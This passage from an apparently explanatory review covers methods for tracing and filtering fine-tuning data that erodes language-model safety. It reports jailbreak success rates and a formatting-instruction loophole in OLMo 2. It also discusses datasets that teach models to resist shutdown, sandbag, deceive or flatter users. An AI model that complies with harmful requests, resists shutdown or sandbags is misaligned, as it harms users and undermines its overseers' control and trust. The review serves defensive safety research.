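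The scores also depend on the model. When the researchers scored the same data with different models, the rankings usually correlated at 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice, and some correlations for career and education advice were negative. Rankings from two training runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Scores from another model were still useful for filtering, but a model's own scores generally worked best.

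The method's main limitation for screening new data is that it explains misalignment only after it has happened. The researchers had to train a model on the bad advice, collect its misaligned answers and then work backwards to the training examples. They got a similar ranking using half of the test questions, so the scores are not simply fitted to the test. But a developer would still have to do one full training run before scoring anything.

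### Filtering a large dataset

Finding the worst 100 rows in a dataset is easier than making the whole dataset safe, because the remaining rows may have the same effect on the model. Reddy and colleagues tested their own method and He and colleagues' two-sided score as filters for Tulu 3, removing the highest-scoring fifth of the data each time. The table shows attack success rates under the automated jailbreak.

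| Model | All data | He and colleagues' score | Reddy and colleagues' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 46.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 35.3% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 49.0% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.3% | 7.0% |

Reddy and colleagues' filter also reduced the success rate by 3 to 7 points for a harder attack, in which the attacker works up to the harmful request gradually over several turns. The score from He and colleagues made almost no difference against this attack.

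Reddy and colleagues' filter works better even though its score is one-sided. It compares each row only with unsafe responses, which should cause the misranking seen in Alpaca. But it uses 43,469 unsafe responses, grouped into clusters instead of averaged into one gradient, and it uses the whole response instead of the first ten tokens. Any of these changes could explain the improvement, and Reddy and colleagues did not test them separately.

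The one-sided score still seems to flag some refusals as harmful answers. The filter removed 39% of the rows from WildJailbreak, a part of Tulu 3 that includes refusals of illegal requests, compared with 20% of the dataset overall. One of the removed rows is a refusal to help someone trade illegal pornography. The models became safer anyway, but a filter that kept such rows might do better.

The filter also tended to remove simple coding tasks, arithmetic word problems, and mathematics solutions containing Python error messages. Reddy and colleagues suggest that direct answers may teach a general habit of immediate compliance, but they did not test this by removing each kind of example and retraining a model.

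### Cost, noise and the choice of references

One gradient for a model with 7 billion parameters takes about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per number, so storing one for each row of Tulu 3 would take about 13 petabytes. Xia and colleagues reduce the storage needed by computing gradients only for a LoRA adapter and compressing each one to 8,192 numbers with a random projection, which roughly preserves dot products. The gradients for Tulu 3 would then take about 15 gigabytes per checkpoint.

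Reddy and colleagues save more time by scoring with a 0.6-billion-parameter model and computing gradients only for its last four blocks of layers. They scored all of Tulu 3 in about an hour on eight H100 processors, so compute is no longer a good reason to avoid gradient scores. Influence functions take more compute, which seems hard to justify for filtering. *DATE-LM* (2025) found that simple gradient scores were much faster than methods that approximate the Hessian, and EK-FAC was only slightly better than cosine similarity in the bad-advice experiments.

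Noise is a more serious problem. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) mixed 250 harmful examples with 4,750 clean Alpaca rows and tried to trace harmful responses to their source. Most gradient methods did poorly, and LESS did only moderately well. In one setting, however, *DATE-LM* found that removing the 30 rows ranked highest by LESS improved safety more than removing WildGuard's top 30. *Concept Influence* (2026) found that gradient methods work best when the unwanted behaviour is far from the subject of the training data, as in emergent misalignment. Content classifiers have the most trouble in these same cases.

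The signal in a single row can still be weak. Reddy and colleagues compared the insecure and secure code datasets with misaligned answers from models already trained on the insecure code. A random insecure row scored higher than a random secure one 86.5% of the time in a Mistral model and 60.4% of the time in a Qwen model. Guessing would give 50%. A filter with the accuracy seen in the Qwen model would delete a lot of secure code.

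Results also depend on the number and subject of the reference examples. When He and colleagues used five harmful references instead of ten, the attack success rate after training on the selected rows fell from 54.8% to 17.1%, so the smaller set missed most of the damaging rows. Replacing the reference requests about illegal activities with hate speech lowered the rate from 66.5% to 40.2%. Both tests used the same rows and the same model.

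Like a classifier's written policy, a gradient score covers only the harms that someone has thought to include. A developer who compares business training data with burglary guides, for example, may learn nothing about whether the business data will make a model dishonest.

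## Scoring examples by internal representations

Representations take less computation than gradients because they need only a forward pass of the text through the model, while gradients also need a slower backward pass. However, a representation describes how the model processes a text now, so the developer has to infer how training on that text would change the model.

### From activations to a ranking

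Most methods start with reference examples, usually harmful requests that each come with a compliant answer and a refusal. The developer runs the model on them, records the activations at one layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

> v = mean activation on compliant answers − mean activation on refusals

The result, v, is a direction in the model's activations, much like the steering vectors for owls and cats. The developer then scales v to a length of one, runs each candidate row through the model, and takes the dot product of the row's activation with v. This dot product, called the row's projection, is high when the model processes the row somewhat as it processes compliance with a harmful request. Sorting by projection puts the most suspicious rows first. Researchers also call v a probe, a general term for a simple tool that reads one property from a model's activations.

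Scoring by internal representations can save a lot of time. *DataShield* timed several methods on 10,000 Alpaca rows with Llama 3. Its own projection method took half an hour and LARF, a similar method, took ten minutes, while the gradient score of He and colleagues took 3.5 hours and SEAL took 40 hours on two processors. A developer can also store the activations and reuse them. At 4,096 numbers per row, the activations for Tulu 3 would fill about 8 gigabytes, and the developer could then check every row against a new direction almost instantly.

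These methods need access to the model's internals. A company that fine-tunes its own model on customers' data can use them, but a customer who only uploads a file cannot.

### Recognising harm but complying

The DataShield researchers wanted to know whether ordinary data weakens refusals because the model stops recognising harmful requests or because it recognises them and answers anyway. They computed two directions in Llama 3, using 100 harmful requests and 100 ordinary ones. One direction separates harmful requests from harmless ones at the end of the prompt, and the other separates compliant answers from refusals. In the middle layers the two directions were almost at right angles, which suggests that the model represents harmfulness and compliance separately.

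After fine-tuning on ordinary data, the model's activations on harmful requests had moved far towards compliance but only slightly towards harmlessness. Harmful and harmless requests still formed clearly separate groups. The researchers conclude that the fine-tuned model recognises harmful requests but has become more compliant in general. Consistent with this, they found that fine-tuning on high-scoring rows changed the model's predictions most in the first few tokens of its answer to a harmful request, where it would normally begin to refuse.

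The evidence that the model still recognises harm is weaker than the evidence that it complies more. Harmful requests and Alpaca requests differ in subject, so a model could distinguish them by topic alone, such as weapons versus recipes. Pairs of requests on one subject, such as opening your own locked door and opening a neighbour's, would be a better test. The explanation also needs a causal test like the one Blank and colleagues ran on animal preferences. Researchers could reverse the shift towards compliance in a fine-tuned model and see whether its refusals return.

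DataShield scores each row by how far its response would move the model towards compliance:

> score = (mean activation on the training response − activation at the end of the prompt) · v

The second term approximates the mean activation on the response that the model would have written itself, because generating that response for every row takes too long. To justify the approximation, the researchers compared average scores with GPT-4's ratings of compliance across several datasets and found correlations above 0.9. That test is much easier than ranking thousands of ordinary answers that all comply, because the datasets contrast clear acceptances with clear refusals.

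### Which layer to read

The direction is clearer at some layers than at others. For each layer, DataShield measures how much of the variation along v lies between the two groups of reference answers:

> layer score = variation between groups / (variation between groups + variation within groups)

A score near one means compliant answers and refusals form two tight, well-separated clusters. The highest scores were at layer 14 in Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 and at layer 19 in Qwen 2.5.

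LARF, the method in Li and colleagues' *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, chooses a layer by intervening on the model. The researchers scaled each layer's weights up or down by 10% or 20% and counted how often the model refused a set of harmless requests that it tends to refuse by mistake. They picked the layer where scaling affected refusals most, which was layer 13 in both Llama models and layer 18 in Qwen 2.5. The two methods may well have picked the same point in the model, since LARF reads the output of its chosen layer, which is the input to the next.

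As a check, Li and colleagues ranked Alpaca using each layer of Llama 3 from 11 to 31 and fine-tuned on the top 1,000 rows from each ranking. The rows chosen at layer 13 did the most damage. LARF scores a row by its cosine similarity to the average harmful answer minus its similarity to the average refusal. As with gradients, leaving out the refusals made the ranking worse at both the top and the bottom.

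### Results on Alpaca and Dolly

To test the rankings, the DataShield researchers fine-tuned each model separately on the 1,000 highest-scoring rows, the 1,000 lowest-scoring rows and 1,000 random rows. They also ranked the data by the probability of being unsafe that Llama Guard 3 assigned to each row based only on its text. The table shows attack success rates on a benchmark of direct harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, these rates were below 13% for all three models.

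| Model and data | Random | DataShield highest | DataShield lowest | Llama Guard highest | Llama Guard lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, Alpaca | 36.8% | 63.8% | 1.5% | 43.8% | 18.8% |
| Llama 3, Dolly | 37.0% | 91.0% | 2.0% | 82.5% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.1, Alpaca | 26.3% | 47.0% | 0.8% | 40.3% | 18.8% |
| Llama 3.1, Dolly | 21.5% | 84.8% | 3.3% | 40.8% | 55.3% |
| Qwen 2.5, Alpaca | 26.3% | 45.5% | 0% | 44.3% | 27.5% |
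| Qwen 2.5, Dolly | 26.8% | 83.5% | 10.2% | 80.0% | 51.0% |

Llama Guard does surprisingly well at finding damaging rows. The rows it ranked highest gave an average attack success rate of 55% across the six combinations, close to the 57% for He and colleagues' gradient score, though below LARF (62%) and DataShield (69%). Its probabilities evidently contain useful information even though it labels nearly every row safe. Part of the reason may be that Dolly is not entirely harmless. One of its high-risk rows explains how to fake a fever with a thermometer and a lightbulb to get out of school.

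The representation scores have a much clearer advantage in finding safe rows. The lowest-ranked rows gave an average rate of 3% with DataShield and 6% with LARF, compared with 30% with the gradient score and 40% with Llama Guard. The last two are no better than random. On Dolly, the rows Llama Guard rated safest did more damage than random ones in all three models. Representations should therefore work much better than a content classifier for selecting a small, safe subset of a large dataset.

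Making a whole dataset safe is harder. When the researchers removed the riskiest fifth of 10,000 Alpaca rows, Llama 3.1's attack success rate fell from 61.75% to 32.5% and Qwen 2.5's from 61.75% to 26.75%. On Dolly, the rate after filtering was still 47% for Llama 3.1, 51.25% for Qwen 2.5 and 60% for Llama 3. The gains were smaller on specialist data. Using LARF instead of random selection lowered Llama 3's rate from 28% to 22% on coding data, but only from 18.75% to 18% on mathematics.

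Some of DataShield's comparisons with other methods look unreliable. Its tables give SEAL the same attack success rate for the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked rows in 16 of 18 tests, which is hardly possible for two different sets of rows. They also give identical results on three benchmarks for two different models after filtering Dolly with GradSafe, another gradient method. The random baselines are also a problem, because Li and colleagues ran what should be nearly the same test on Dolly and got between 50% and 56% for random rows, about twice DataShield's figures for two of the three models. The difference between high-scoring and low-scoring rows is large enough to hold despite such errors, but DataShield's exact advantage over other methods may not hold.

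### Harmful answers made of ordinary words

Most words in a harmful answer are harmless. Suppose that only 5 tokens in a 100-token answer make it dangerous. Its mean activation is then

> 0.05 × (average over the dangerous tokens) + 0.95 × (average over the rest)

and a row can score highly just by sharing the grammar and tone of the rest. Subtracting a refusal helps only as far as the refusal uses the same kind of ordinary language.

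DABUF, the first version of Pan and colleagues' method, compares gradients instead of activations. In their tests, it found about as many harmful rows as Llama Guard but left the retrained model much safer. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* (2026) develops the approach for both hidden states and gradients, and identifies neutral tokens as the main source of noise. Its method, DRA, reduces these tokens' influence on the reference examples and the training data before comparing the two. In filtering jailbreaks and detecting gender bias, DRA significantly improved on ordinary attribution and outperformed the best existing methods, most of them based on moderation classifiers.

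### Tracing a fault in OLMo 2

The studies discussed so far use reference examples that researchers prepared in advance. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) instead begins with a fault in a released model. Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri studied OLMo 2 7B, whose developers published versions from before and after preference tuning. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

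Before preference tuning, OLMo 2 refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. Afterwards, it still refused the plain request but complied in 95% of attempts when the request ended with "no more than 50 words". Xiao and Aranguri found the same pattern across 120 harmful requests with formatting instructions, taken from a collection of real chatbot conversations. The pattern was even stronger in the larger, 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2.

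To build the probe, they had another model write 8,000 harmful requests and kept the 150 that triggered the fault. For each request, they ran the answers from before and after preference tuning through the earlier copy of the model and took the difference in mean activations. The probe was the average of these 150 differences. When they added it to the earlier model's activations, that model also began to comply with harmful requests, but only those that included a formatting instruction. The probe therefore captured this particular fault and not just a general willingness to answer.

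The preference data contains about 378,000 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. Xiao and Aranguri subtracted the activations for the rejected answer from those for the preferred one, and ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity of this difference to the probe. They then removed the top 30,000 pairs and repeated the preference tuning, which reduced harmful answers by 63%. Scores in mathematics and instruction following hardly changed, though the model refused slightly more harmless requests.

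The top pairs were mostly crude or sexual requests where the preferred answer complied and the rejected one refused. Swapping the two answers reduced the fault by 78% but slightly worsened performance in mathematics. The developers of OLMo 2 had collected answers from 20 language models and used GPT-4o to grade them, so GPT-4o apparently gave some compliant answers higher marks than refusals. Dropping every pair with an answer from any of four source models reduced the fault most, by 84%.

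Goodfire compared the probe with LESS and with a language model that rated how toxic each answer was. The probe did best of the three when they removed 30,000 pairs, but LESS and the language model both did better than the probe when they removed the fewest pairs. Once they had the probe, scoring the dataset cost about $30, against $320 for LESS and $500 for the language model.

Those figures leave out the cost of finding the 150 requests. Xiao and Aranguri had both copies of the model answer each of the 8,000 requests 100 times with formatting instructions and 100 times without. A language model would then have to score 3.2 million answers, over four times as many as in the whole preference dataset. At the same price per answer, the scoring alone would cost about $2,100. LESS shares this cost because it used the same 150 requests, but the toxicity ratings did not need them. The probe is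 therefore cheap only for someone who already has suitable examples or plans to reuse it.

Someone reading the text could also have found this problem fairly easily, because most of the damaging pairs openly rewarded compliance with objectionable requests. The result is good evidence that a probe can trace a real fault to its source, but weaker evidence that it can do so when the rows look harmless.

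### From a direction to a change in the model

All these methods assume that training on a row that lies along a direction will push the model in that direction. In one simple case, it is possible to calculate the push exactly. Let h be the final activation from which the model predicts the next token, u(t) the output weights for token t, p(t) the probability the model gives that token, and y the token in the training data. Ignoring a final rescaling step, the change in h that lowers the loss fastest is

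> u(y) − Σ p(t) u(t)

The push is the vector for the training token y minus the average token vector, weighted by the model's predicted probabilities. If the model already gave y a probability of 1, the two terms cancel and the push is zero.

DataShield's ideal score has a similar form, because it subtracts the model's own response from the training response. LARF's score omits this subtraction, so it can rank a cheerful answer as risky even if the model would have written the same answer without training on it. DataShield's shortcut falls between the two, since the activation at the end of the prompt reflects only part of what the model is about to write. Even an accurate estimate of the push on a packing list does not show how much of it will carry over to a request about burglary.

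*Where Did It Go Wrong?* tries to close some of this gap by combining representations with the gradient of the loss with respect to those representations, which avoids computing gradients for billions of parameters. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) trains a separate encoder for the task, on the grounds that ordinary representations were not optimised to predict the effects of training.

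*Concept Influence* gives the simple scores some theoretical support by showing that projection differences and linear probes are first-order approximations of its own, more elaborate influence method. The two approximations ran over 20 times faster than gradient methods and did about as well when the training data and the test covered similar subjects. The study also found that training on only the high-scoring rows can be much more harmful than training on the full dataset. Training on all of the insecure code gave an "evil" score of about 1%, while training on the most influential 10% to 20% gave around 10%.

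Projection scores can also fail to predict the effect of training. Vetter and colleagues' stories about villains lay along the right direction, but training on them did not reliably shift the model in that direction, while training on questions and answers made from the same material did. A projection score therefore seems safest for comparing examples in the same format.

### Length and format

Format may also distort the direction itself. Answers to harmful requests tend to be long and detailed, while refusals are short and alike. Subtracting one group's average representation from the other's therefore gives a direction that partly represents the length or specificity of the answers.

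DataShield's rankings of Dolly seem consistent with this. In all three models, the high-risk rows had much longer responses and came disproportionately from brainstorming and open questions, such as a request for views on parenting. The low-risk rows were mostly classification, information extraction and questions about a supplied passage, such as where Keanu Reeves and his parents are from. The researchers suggest that open-ended answers do more to make a model compliant. That may be true, but the direction could also favour length, and the damage could come from something else that long answers share.

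Researchers could test the role of length by ranking Dolly by length alone and measuring how much damage the longest rows do, or by building the direction from compliant answers and refusals of equal length. Length was a poor predictor in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, but every row there was bad advice, so the rows probably varied much less than Dolly's.

Format could also explain why models trained on low-risk rows answered fewer harmful requests than the original models did. A model just trained on short factual answers may respond to a request for burglary instructions with a few useless words, which a judge would count as safe. Such a model might be no better at refusing, and it would be worse at ordinary tasks that need a long answer.

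### Missing and changing directions

A direction, like a gradient score, covers only the harms that its reference examples represent, so it may miss other kinds of misbehaviour. Li, Dai and colleagues found that removing a direction taken from insecure code made a model trained on bad medical advice more misaligned.

Goodfire has tried to find unwanted behaviour without choosing a direction first. Xiao and Aranguri took random prompts, computed how OLMo 2's activations differed between its answers before and after preference tuning, and grouped the prompts with the training pairs that showed similar differences. Some groups reflected longer greetings or changes in formatting, and two collected harmful requests that the model had started to answer. One of those two was matched with training pairs that favoured refusal, so the model had learned the opposite of what they were meant to teach.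 Xiao and Aranguri do not claim that the grouping alone would have led them to the fault with formatting instructions. It also requires a model that has already finished training. Related methods look for many concepts in a preference dataset, as in Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, or predict changes in a model's values, as in the work of Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*

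Directions can also change during training. DataShield and LARF compute theirs once, from the original model, but after thousands of steps the same direction might no longer separate compliance from refusal. Goodfire's result is mildly reassuring, because a probe built from the earlier copy of OLMo 2 still picked out pairs that mattered by the end of preference tuning. A developer can check more directly by recomputing the direction at several points in training, using the same harmless prompts for comparison each time, as *Harmfulness Directions in OLMo* does.

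### An independent comparison

Most of these results come from researchers testing their own method against others. Rosser, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Data Filtering Works a Lot Worse Than You Would Expect*, compared several existing kinds of score without promoting any. They first mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations, then used each method to remove half of the data and fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on the rest.

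| Method used to remove rows | Share of risky advice removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC (gradients) | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Activation differences | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Trained probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge (text only) | 97.3% | 0% |

Both representation methods beat EK-FAC, but a language model reading the text beat them all. Risky financial advice is easy to recognise, so this result fits earlier evidence that content screening works well when the harm is visible. The activation method removed slightly less of the risky advice than EK-FAC but left the model about half as misaligned, perhaps because the rows it found were more influential.

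Rosser, Lee and colleagues then tried the same methods on habits that OLMo 3 shows after ordinary fine-tuning, such as telling users that their feelings are valid, presenting both sides of an issue and using bold type. They removed the 10% or 25% of about 25,000 training examples that each method ranked highest, then retrained the model. For most habits, no method did better than removing examples at random. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained both "valid" and a word such as "feeling", yet removing the 10% that a method ranked highest did not make the model say "your feelings are valid" less often. Stripping all the bold type from the training data also did not reduce the share of answers with bold type. A reader who tried a quick replication, however, reported that stripping it did help when applied to the right examples.

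They suspect that the model had already learned to act as an assistant in an earlier stage of training, which included Tulu 3, and that almost any fine-tuning data brings out this character. Training on coding problems alone produced most of the same habits. If that is right, a score can correctly identify the rows that most resemble a behaviour, and removing them can still change nothing, because the remaining rows bring out the same character.

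Refusal was the main exception. Removing the flagged rows made the model refuse less, and adding flagged rows to the coding data made it refuse more. This is only partly encouraging for DataShield and LARF, because rows that teach refusal are easy to recognise, whereas those methods are meant to find rows that weaken refusal without containing any refusals. Retraining also took more time and money in these experiments than all the scoring, so cheaper scoring saves little if a developer still has to retrain the model to check whether the filter worked.

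## Predicting what a whole dataset will teach

Removing the highest-scoring rows can leave a dataset's effect unchanged, so another approach is to predict what a model will learn from the dataset as a whole. Researchers have tried three ways to do this without training on the data: reading a sample, simulating the data's effect inside the original model, and testing which concepts the data rewards.

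### Why the dataset is often the right unit

Some effects exist only in the dataset as a whole, such as a preference for owls passed on by thousands of number lists. Others come from missing rows, which no method can score, as when Tulu 3 learned to reject true claims about inventors.

Predictions about datasets are also easier to check. A few training runs can show whether a dataset makes a model more dishonest, but the effect of one row is usually smaller than the difference between two runs on identical data.

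But a model rarely trains on only one dataset. The 600 old bird names had little effect until Clarke and colleagues added 20,000 current ones, so a correct prediction for either set alone would have been wrong for the two combined. Most experiments below fine-tune a model on a single dataset.

### Guessing a side effect from the text

Ye and colleagues built their collection of 6,575 datasets partly to test prediction methods. Each dataset has about 150 prompts and responses, and each taught a small Qwen model at least one of eight behaviours. Four are safety failures: encouraging self-harm, suggesting drunk driving, threatening the user and resisting shutdown. In the other four, the model speaks as if it lived in the nineteenth century, becomes distressed under criticism, steers people towards academic careers, or sides with a superior alien civilisation against humanity.

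Many of the datasets look ordinary, and a language model rated them as natural as samples of Tulu 3. One consists of everyday questions with answers unrelated to distress, yet the model trained on it apologises repeatedly when criticised. But the effects are often small. A dataset could qualify even if only three of the trained model's 75 to 96 test answers showed some sign of the behaviour, as long as the average score was clearly above the original model's.

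Ye and colleagues chose 64 datasets and recruited 25 machine-learning researchers to see whether experts could predict these effects. Each participant read nine datasets and picked which of the eight behaviours each one would cause. They saw ten rows of each dataset at first and could open the rest. One of the nine was an attention check that displayed its behaviour openly. Four people failed it, which left 168 predictions from 21 people.

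After the study, Ye and colleagues found that many of the datasets caused several of the eight behaviours. They therefore counted an answer as correct if the dataset caused the chosen behaviour, even if it was built to cause another. A random guess is right half the time under this rule. The table also shows the results under the original rule, which accepted only the intended behaviour.

| Answers counted as correct | Random guess | Researchers | GPT-5.6 Sol |
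|---|---|---|---|
| Any behaviour the dataset causes | 50% | 63% | 86% |
| Only the intended behaviour | 12.5% | 21% | 57% |

The first rule is too lenient. Because 67% of the datasets made the model resist shutdown, predicting this every time would have beaten the researchers. When GPT-5.6 Sol missed the intended behaviour, it usually predicted shutdown resistance, which accounts for most of its correct answers in those cases. The second rule is too strict, because it marks some true predictions as wrong. But always giving the same answer scores only about 12.5% under it, so GPT-5.6 Sol's 57% is better evidence that it detects something in the data that most experts miss.

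Both versions of the test are easier than a developer's task, because the reader knows that every dataset has a side effect and that it is one of eight listed options. In a harder version, Claude Opus 4.8 listed up to four possible effects for each dataset without seeing the options. For 19% of the datasets, none of its guesses even loosely matched the intended behaviour. Larger models were not reliably better. The researchers also did worse on the datasets where language models did poorly, and on those that looked most natural.

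### Effects that carry over to other models

Predicting from text alone works best when an effect depends on the data and not on one model's quirks. Of the effects Ye and colleagues found, 72% appeared in all five of the other models tested. Over 90% of the datasets worked on the Llama models, and 82% worked on a Qwen model eight times the size of the original. The results also varied by behaviour, as 85% of the datasets for the nineteenth-century persona worked on all five models, but only 55% of those for drunk driving did.

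The most surprising datasets were the least likely to work on other models. When language models had correctly picked a dataset's behaviour from the list, the dataset worked on all five other models 84% of the time. When all three predicting models had missed it, the figure was 53%. Surprising effects may depend more on quirks of the original Qwen model, as the effects of number lists often do. Or they may be weaker and so fail the significance test more often. Comparing surprising and unsurprising datasets with equally strong effects would help separate these explanations.

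Ye and colleagues found that some datasets produce a side effect in one training run but not when a model is trained on them again, so the same forecast can look right after one run and wrong after the next. A fairer test would repeat the training several times and ask the forecaster to predict how often the effect appears.

### Forecasting whether a failure will appear

A developer usually needs to know whether a dataset will cause a problem at all. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests this with over 5,000 questions, each about one model, one dataset and one kind of failure. The questions cover 17 models, 32 datasets of about 1,000 rows each, and 16 failures, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming).

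Ten of the datasets each show one kind of failure in one field, such as an engineering assistant that keeps asking for more access. A GPT-5 monitor had checked that a safety reviewer would not flag the answers in these datasets. Six more contain accurate questions and answers. The other 16 come from two ordinary post-training collections, and in most of them bad examples make up 10%, 25% or 50% of the rows.

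To find the true outcomes, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the models and gave them 200 multiple-choice questions for each failure, with one misaligned option per question. They counted a failure if the model chose that option significantly more often than before fine-tuning, and the increase was larger than harmless fine-tuning usually causes in that model. The final test had 426 forecasting questions about the five strongest models and about datasets the forecasters had not seen. The failure appeared in 22% of these cases.

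Language models did poorly when simply asked for a probability. The main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen case where the failure appeared than to a randomly chosen case where it did not. Guessing scores 0.5, and the 17 models tested scored between 0.48 and 0.65. Showing them more than 100 rows of the dataset did not help. Models asked to predict how training would affect them scored 0.448.

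GPT-5.6 Sol did very well in the human study, but it was right only 48.8% of the time on a version of this test with equal numbers of positive and negative cases. The most likely explanation is that every dataset in the human study had an effect and the model had to say which, while here it had to judge whether an effect would be large enough to count. A model may be able to predict the direction of a dataset's effect without being able to predict its size.

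### Breaking the forecast into parts

Chen and colleagues did better by dividing the problem. First, a GPT-5 agent samples 100 to 200 rows and writes a short report on any patterns that might corrupt a model. A second language model reads the report and scores how coherently the data pushes towards each of the 16 failures. The highest of these scores measures the dataset's broad push towards misbehaviour. A simple statistical model then combines this with three other numbers:

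> log-odds of the failure = −1.97
> + 0.96 × how often this failure appeared in earlier training runs
> + 2.40 × the dataset's broad push
> − 0.50 × its push towards this particular failure
> − 0.19 × how often the model already shows the failure

Each input is measured in standard deviations from its average. When all four are average, the predicted probability is 12%. If both push scores are one standard deviation higher, it rises to 48%. The two push scores are almost identical, with a correlation of 0.97, so the negative weight on the particular push does not mean that pushing towards a failure prevents it. Leaving out the particular push made no real difference to the results.

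This forecaster reached an AUROC of 0.801 and was right 69.7% of the time on the balanced test, well above chance. But if 22 of 100 possible failures will really appear, and the forecaster is equally accurate on those that will and those that won't, it would catch about 15 of the 22 and wrongly warn about 24 of the other 78, so most of its warnings would be false.

The next table shows the forecaster's AUROC with different inputs. The second column compares cases of the same failure, so it measures how well the forecaster can tell a risky dataset or model from a safe one. The third compares cases from the same dataset.

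| Inputs | All cases | Same failure | Same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| How common the failure is | 0.713 | 0.500 | 0.824 |
| That, plus the model's earlier rate | 0.736 | 0.700 | 0.841 |
| Both, plus the dataset's broad push | 0.802 | 0.800 | 0.842 |

Predictions based only on how common each failure is, without looking at the data, are better than those of every language model that simply gave a probability. But these rates are the same for every dataset, so they cannot help a developer choose between two of them. Reading the data makes that comparison much better.

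Reading the data barely helps the forecaster compare different failures and different models within one dataset. Three of the forecaster's four inputs are the same for every model, so it mainly estimates how hazardous a dataset is in general. It could hardly have predicted that the same Alpaca rows would damage Llama 3.1 far more than Llama 3.

That limitation matters because the model makes a large difference. Chen and colleagues attributed 8% of the variation in training outcomes to the kind of failure, 33% to the dataset and 19% to the model. The remaining 40% came from particular combinations of model and dataset, or from noise. These are rough upper estimates for each factor, but they make it doubtful that any forecaster could do very well from the text alone.

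Language models predict better when they are also given the results of weaker models trained on the same data. The scores of the three tested rose from 0.57–0.64 to 0.72–0.76, with most of the gain coming from the first weaker model's results. This method requires training a weaker model on the data before making the forecast. The combined forecaster doesn't, but it had to learn from the results of 154 earlier fine-tuning runs on other datasets.

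### From a forecast to a filter

A developer who has been warned about a dataset still has to work out which rows to remove. Chen and colleagues gave the forecast and its reasons to a language model, which then judged each row. On a test mixture, this raised the share of sandbagging rows the model caught from 2% to 21%.

They then filtered 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, an ordinary chat dataset, removing about a quarter. On the multiple-choice test, all four models were less misaligned after training on the filtered data than after training on the full set. But removing rows at random sometimes worked better. For GPT-4.1, training on all the data raised the rate of misaligned choices by 1.3 percentage points, the filtered data by 1.2, and the same number of random rows by 0.7. For a small Qwen model, the filter was clearly better, with the filtered data raising the rate by 0.9 points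 and the random rows by 4.1.

In longer conversations, the benefit for GPT-4.1 was too small to detect. Chen and colleagues had another model question each version in 1,500 conversations and rated how concerning its behaviour was from 1 to 10. The average was 2.95 without filtering and 2.91 with it. UltraChat probably contains little for a filter to remove. When they replaced 10% of its rows with sycophantic advice, filtering reduced the added misalignment on the multiple-choice test by 26% in one model and 59% in another.

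### Simulating the training

Reading is no use when the text contains nothing suspicious, as with the number lists in subliminal learning. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, instead use the model itself to predict what it will learn, a task they call Data2Behavior. They run the original model on every row and record its activations at the last token. For each layer, they average these into one vector, m. They then ask the model test questions and add m to its activations as it answers:

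> changed activation = ordinary activation + α × m

The number α sets the strength. If the model starts naming pandas as its favourite animal, the method predicts that training on the data would have the same effect. The steering vectors that Blank and colleagues used to study subliminal learning are differences between two averages, but m is not, so it also contains features of the dataset's ordinary language and format.

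The simulation takes much less computing time than fine-tuning. For a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, the simulation took 449 seconds on the panda data and fine-tuning took 2,519. Across the four comparisons that Wang and colleagues report, the simulation took between 10% and 27% of the fine-tuning time, which they summarise as about 20%.

The main test used four datasets that carry a preference without mentioning it. A keyword search and a GPT-4o judge found nothing in any of them. The table shows how often the Qwen model named each favourite.

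| Hidden preference | Before training | After training | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

The first two predictions are good. The third gets the direction right but badly underestimates the effect, predicting 22% when the trained model names Reagan almost every time. Increasing α does not solve this. In a test with smaller samples of the Reagan data, the prediction peaked at around 20% and then fell as the model began to write nonsense.

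The New York prediction is wrong in direction but still somewhat informative. Training on control data with no hidden preference lowered the city's rate even further, to 0.8%, so the biased data favoured New York relative to the control. The simulation may have captured the effect specific to this data but missed the effect that any similar fine-tuning would have on the model. A developer could check for this by training once on neutral data and comparing future predictions with that result.

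A more serious problem is the choice of α. Wang and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and reported the best result as their prediction, but someone forecasting before training has no outcome to guide that choice. The choice can change the prediction greatly. For ordinary Alpaca instructions with no safety topics, the predicted rate of unsafe answers was 46.9% with α at 1, 52.1% at 2 and 1.1% at 3. The real rate rose from 40.75% to 44.85% with training. The researchers reported 52.1%, though 46.9% was closer.

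They also treated changes below a threshold as no change, and the threshold varied with the model and task. This makes it hard to know how often the method would flag harmless data. A convincing test would choose α and the threshold using some datasets and then apply the same values to new ones.

The simulation did correctly predict that both the secure and the insecure code datasets would make the Qwen model somewhat less safe. It might do worse on realistic mixtures. On the Reagan data, averaging over four rows worked about as well as averaging over 256, probably because every row carried the preference. If only one row in a hundred carried it, the average would contain much less of it. The method also needs access to the model's activations, so a customer could not use it on a model such as GPT-4.1.

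### Testing which concepts the data rewards

Both forecasting and simulation start with a list of behaviours to look for. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, try to get the list from the data. They work with preference datasets and use a sparse autoencoder to find features, such as formality or flattery, in the model's activations on the answers. They then test statistically whether each feature differs between the preferred and rejected answers by more than chance would explain.

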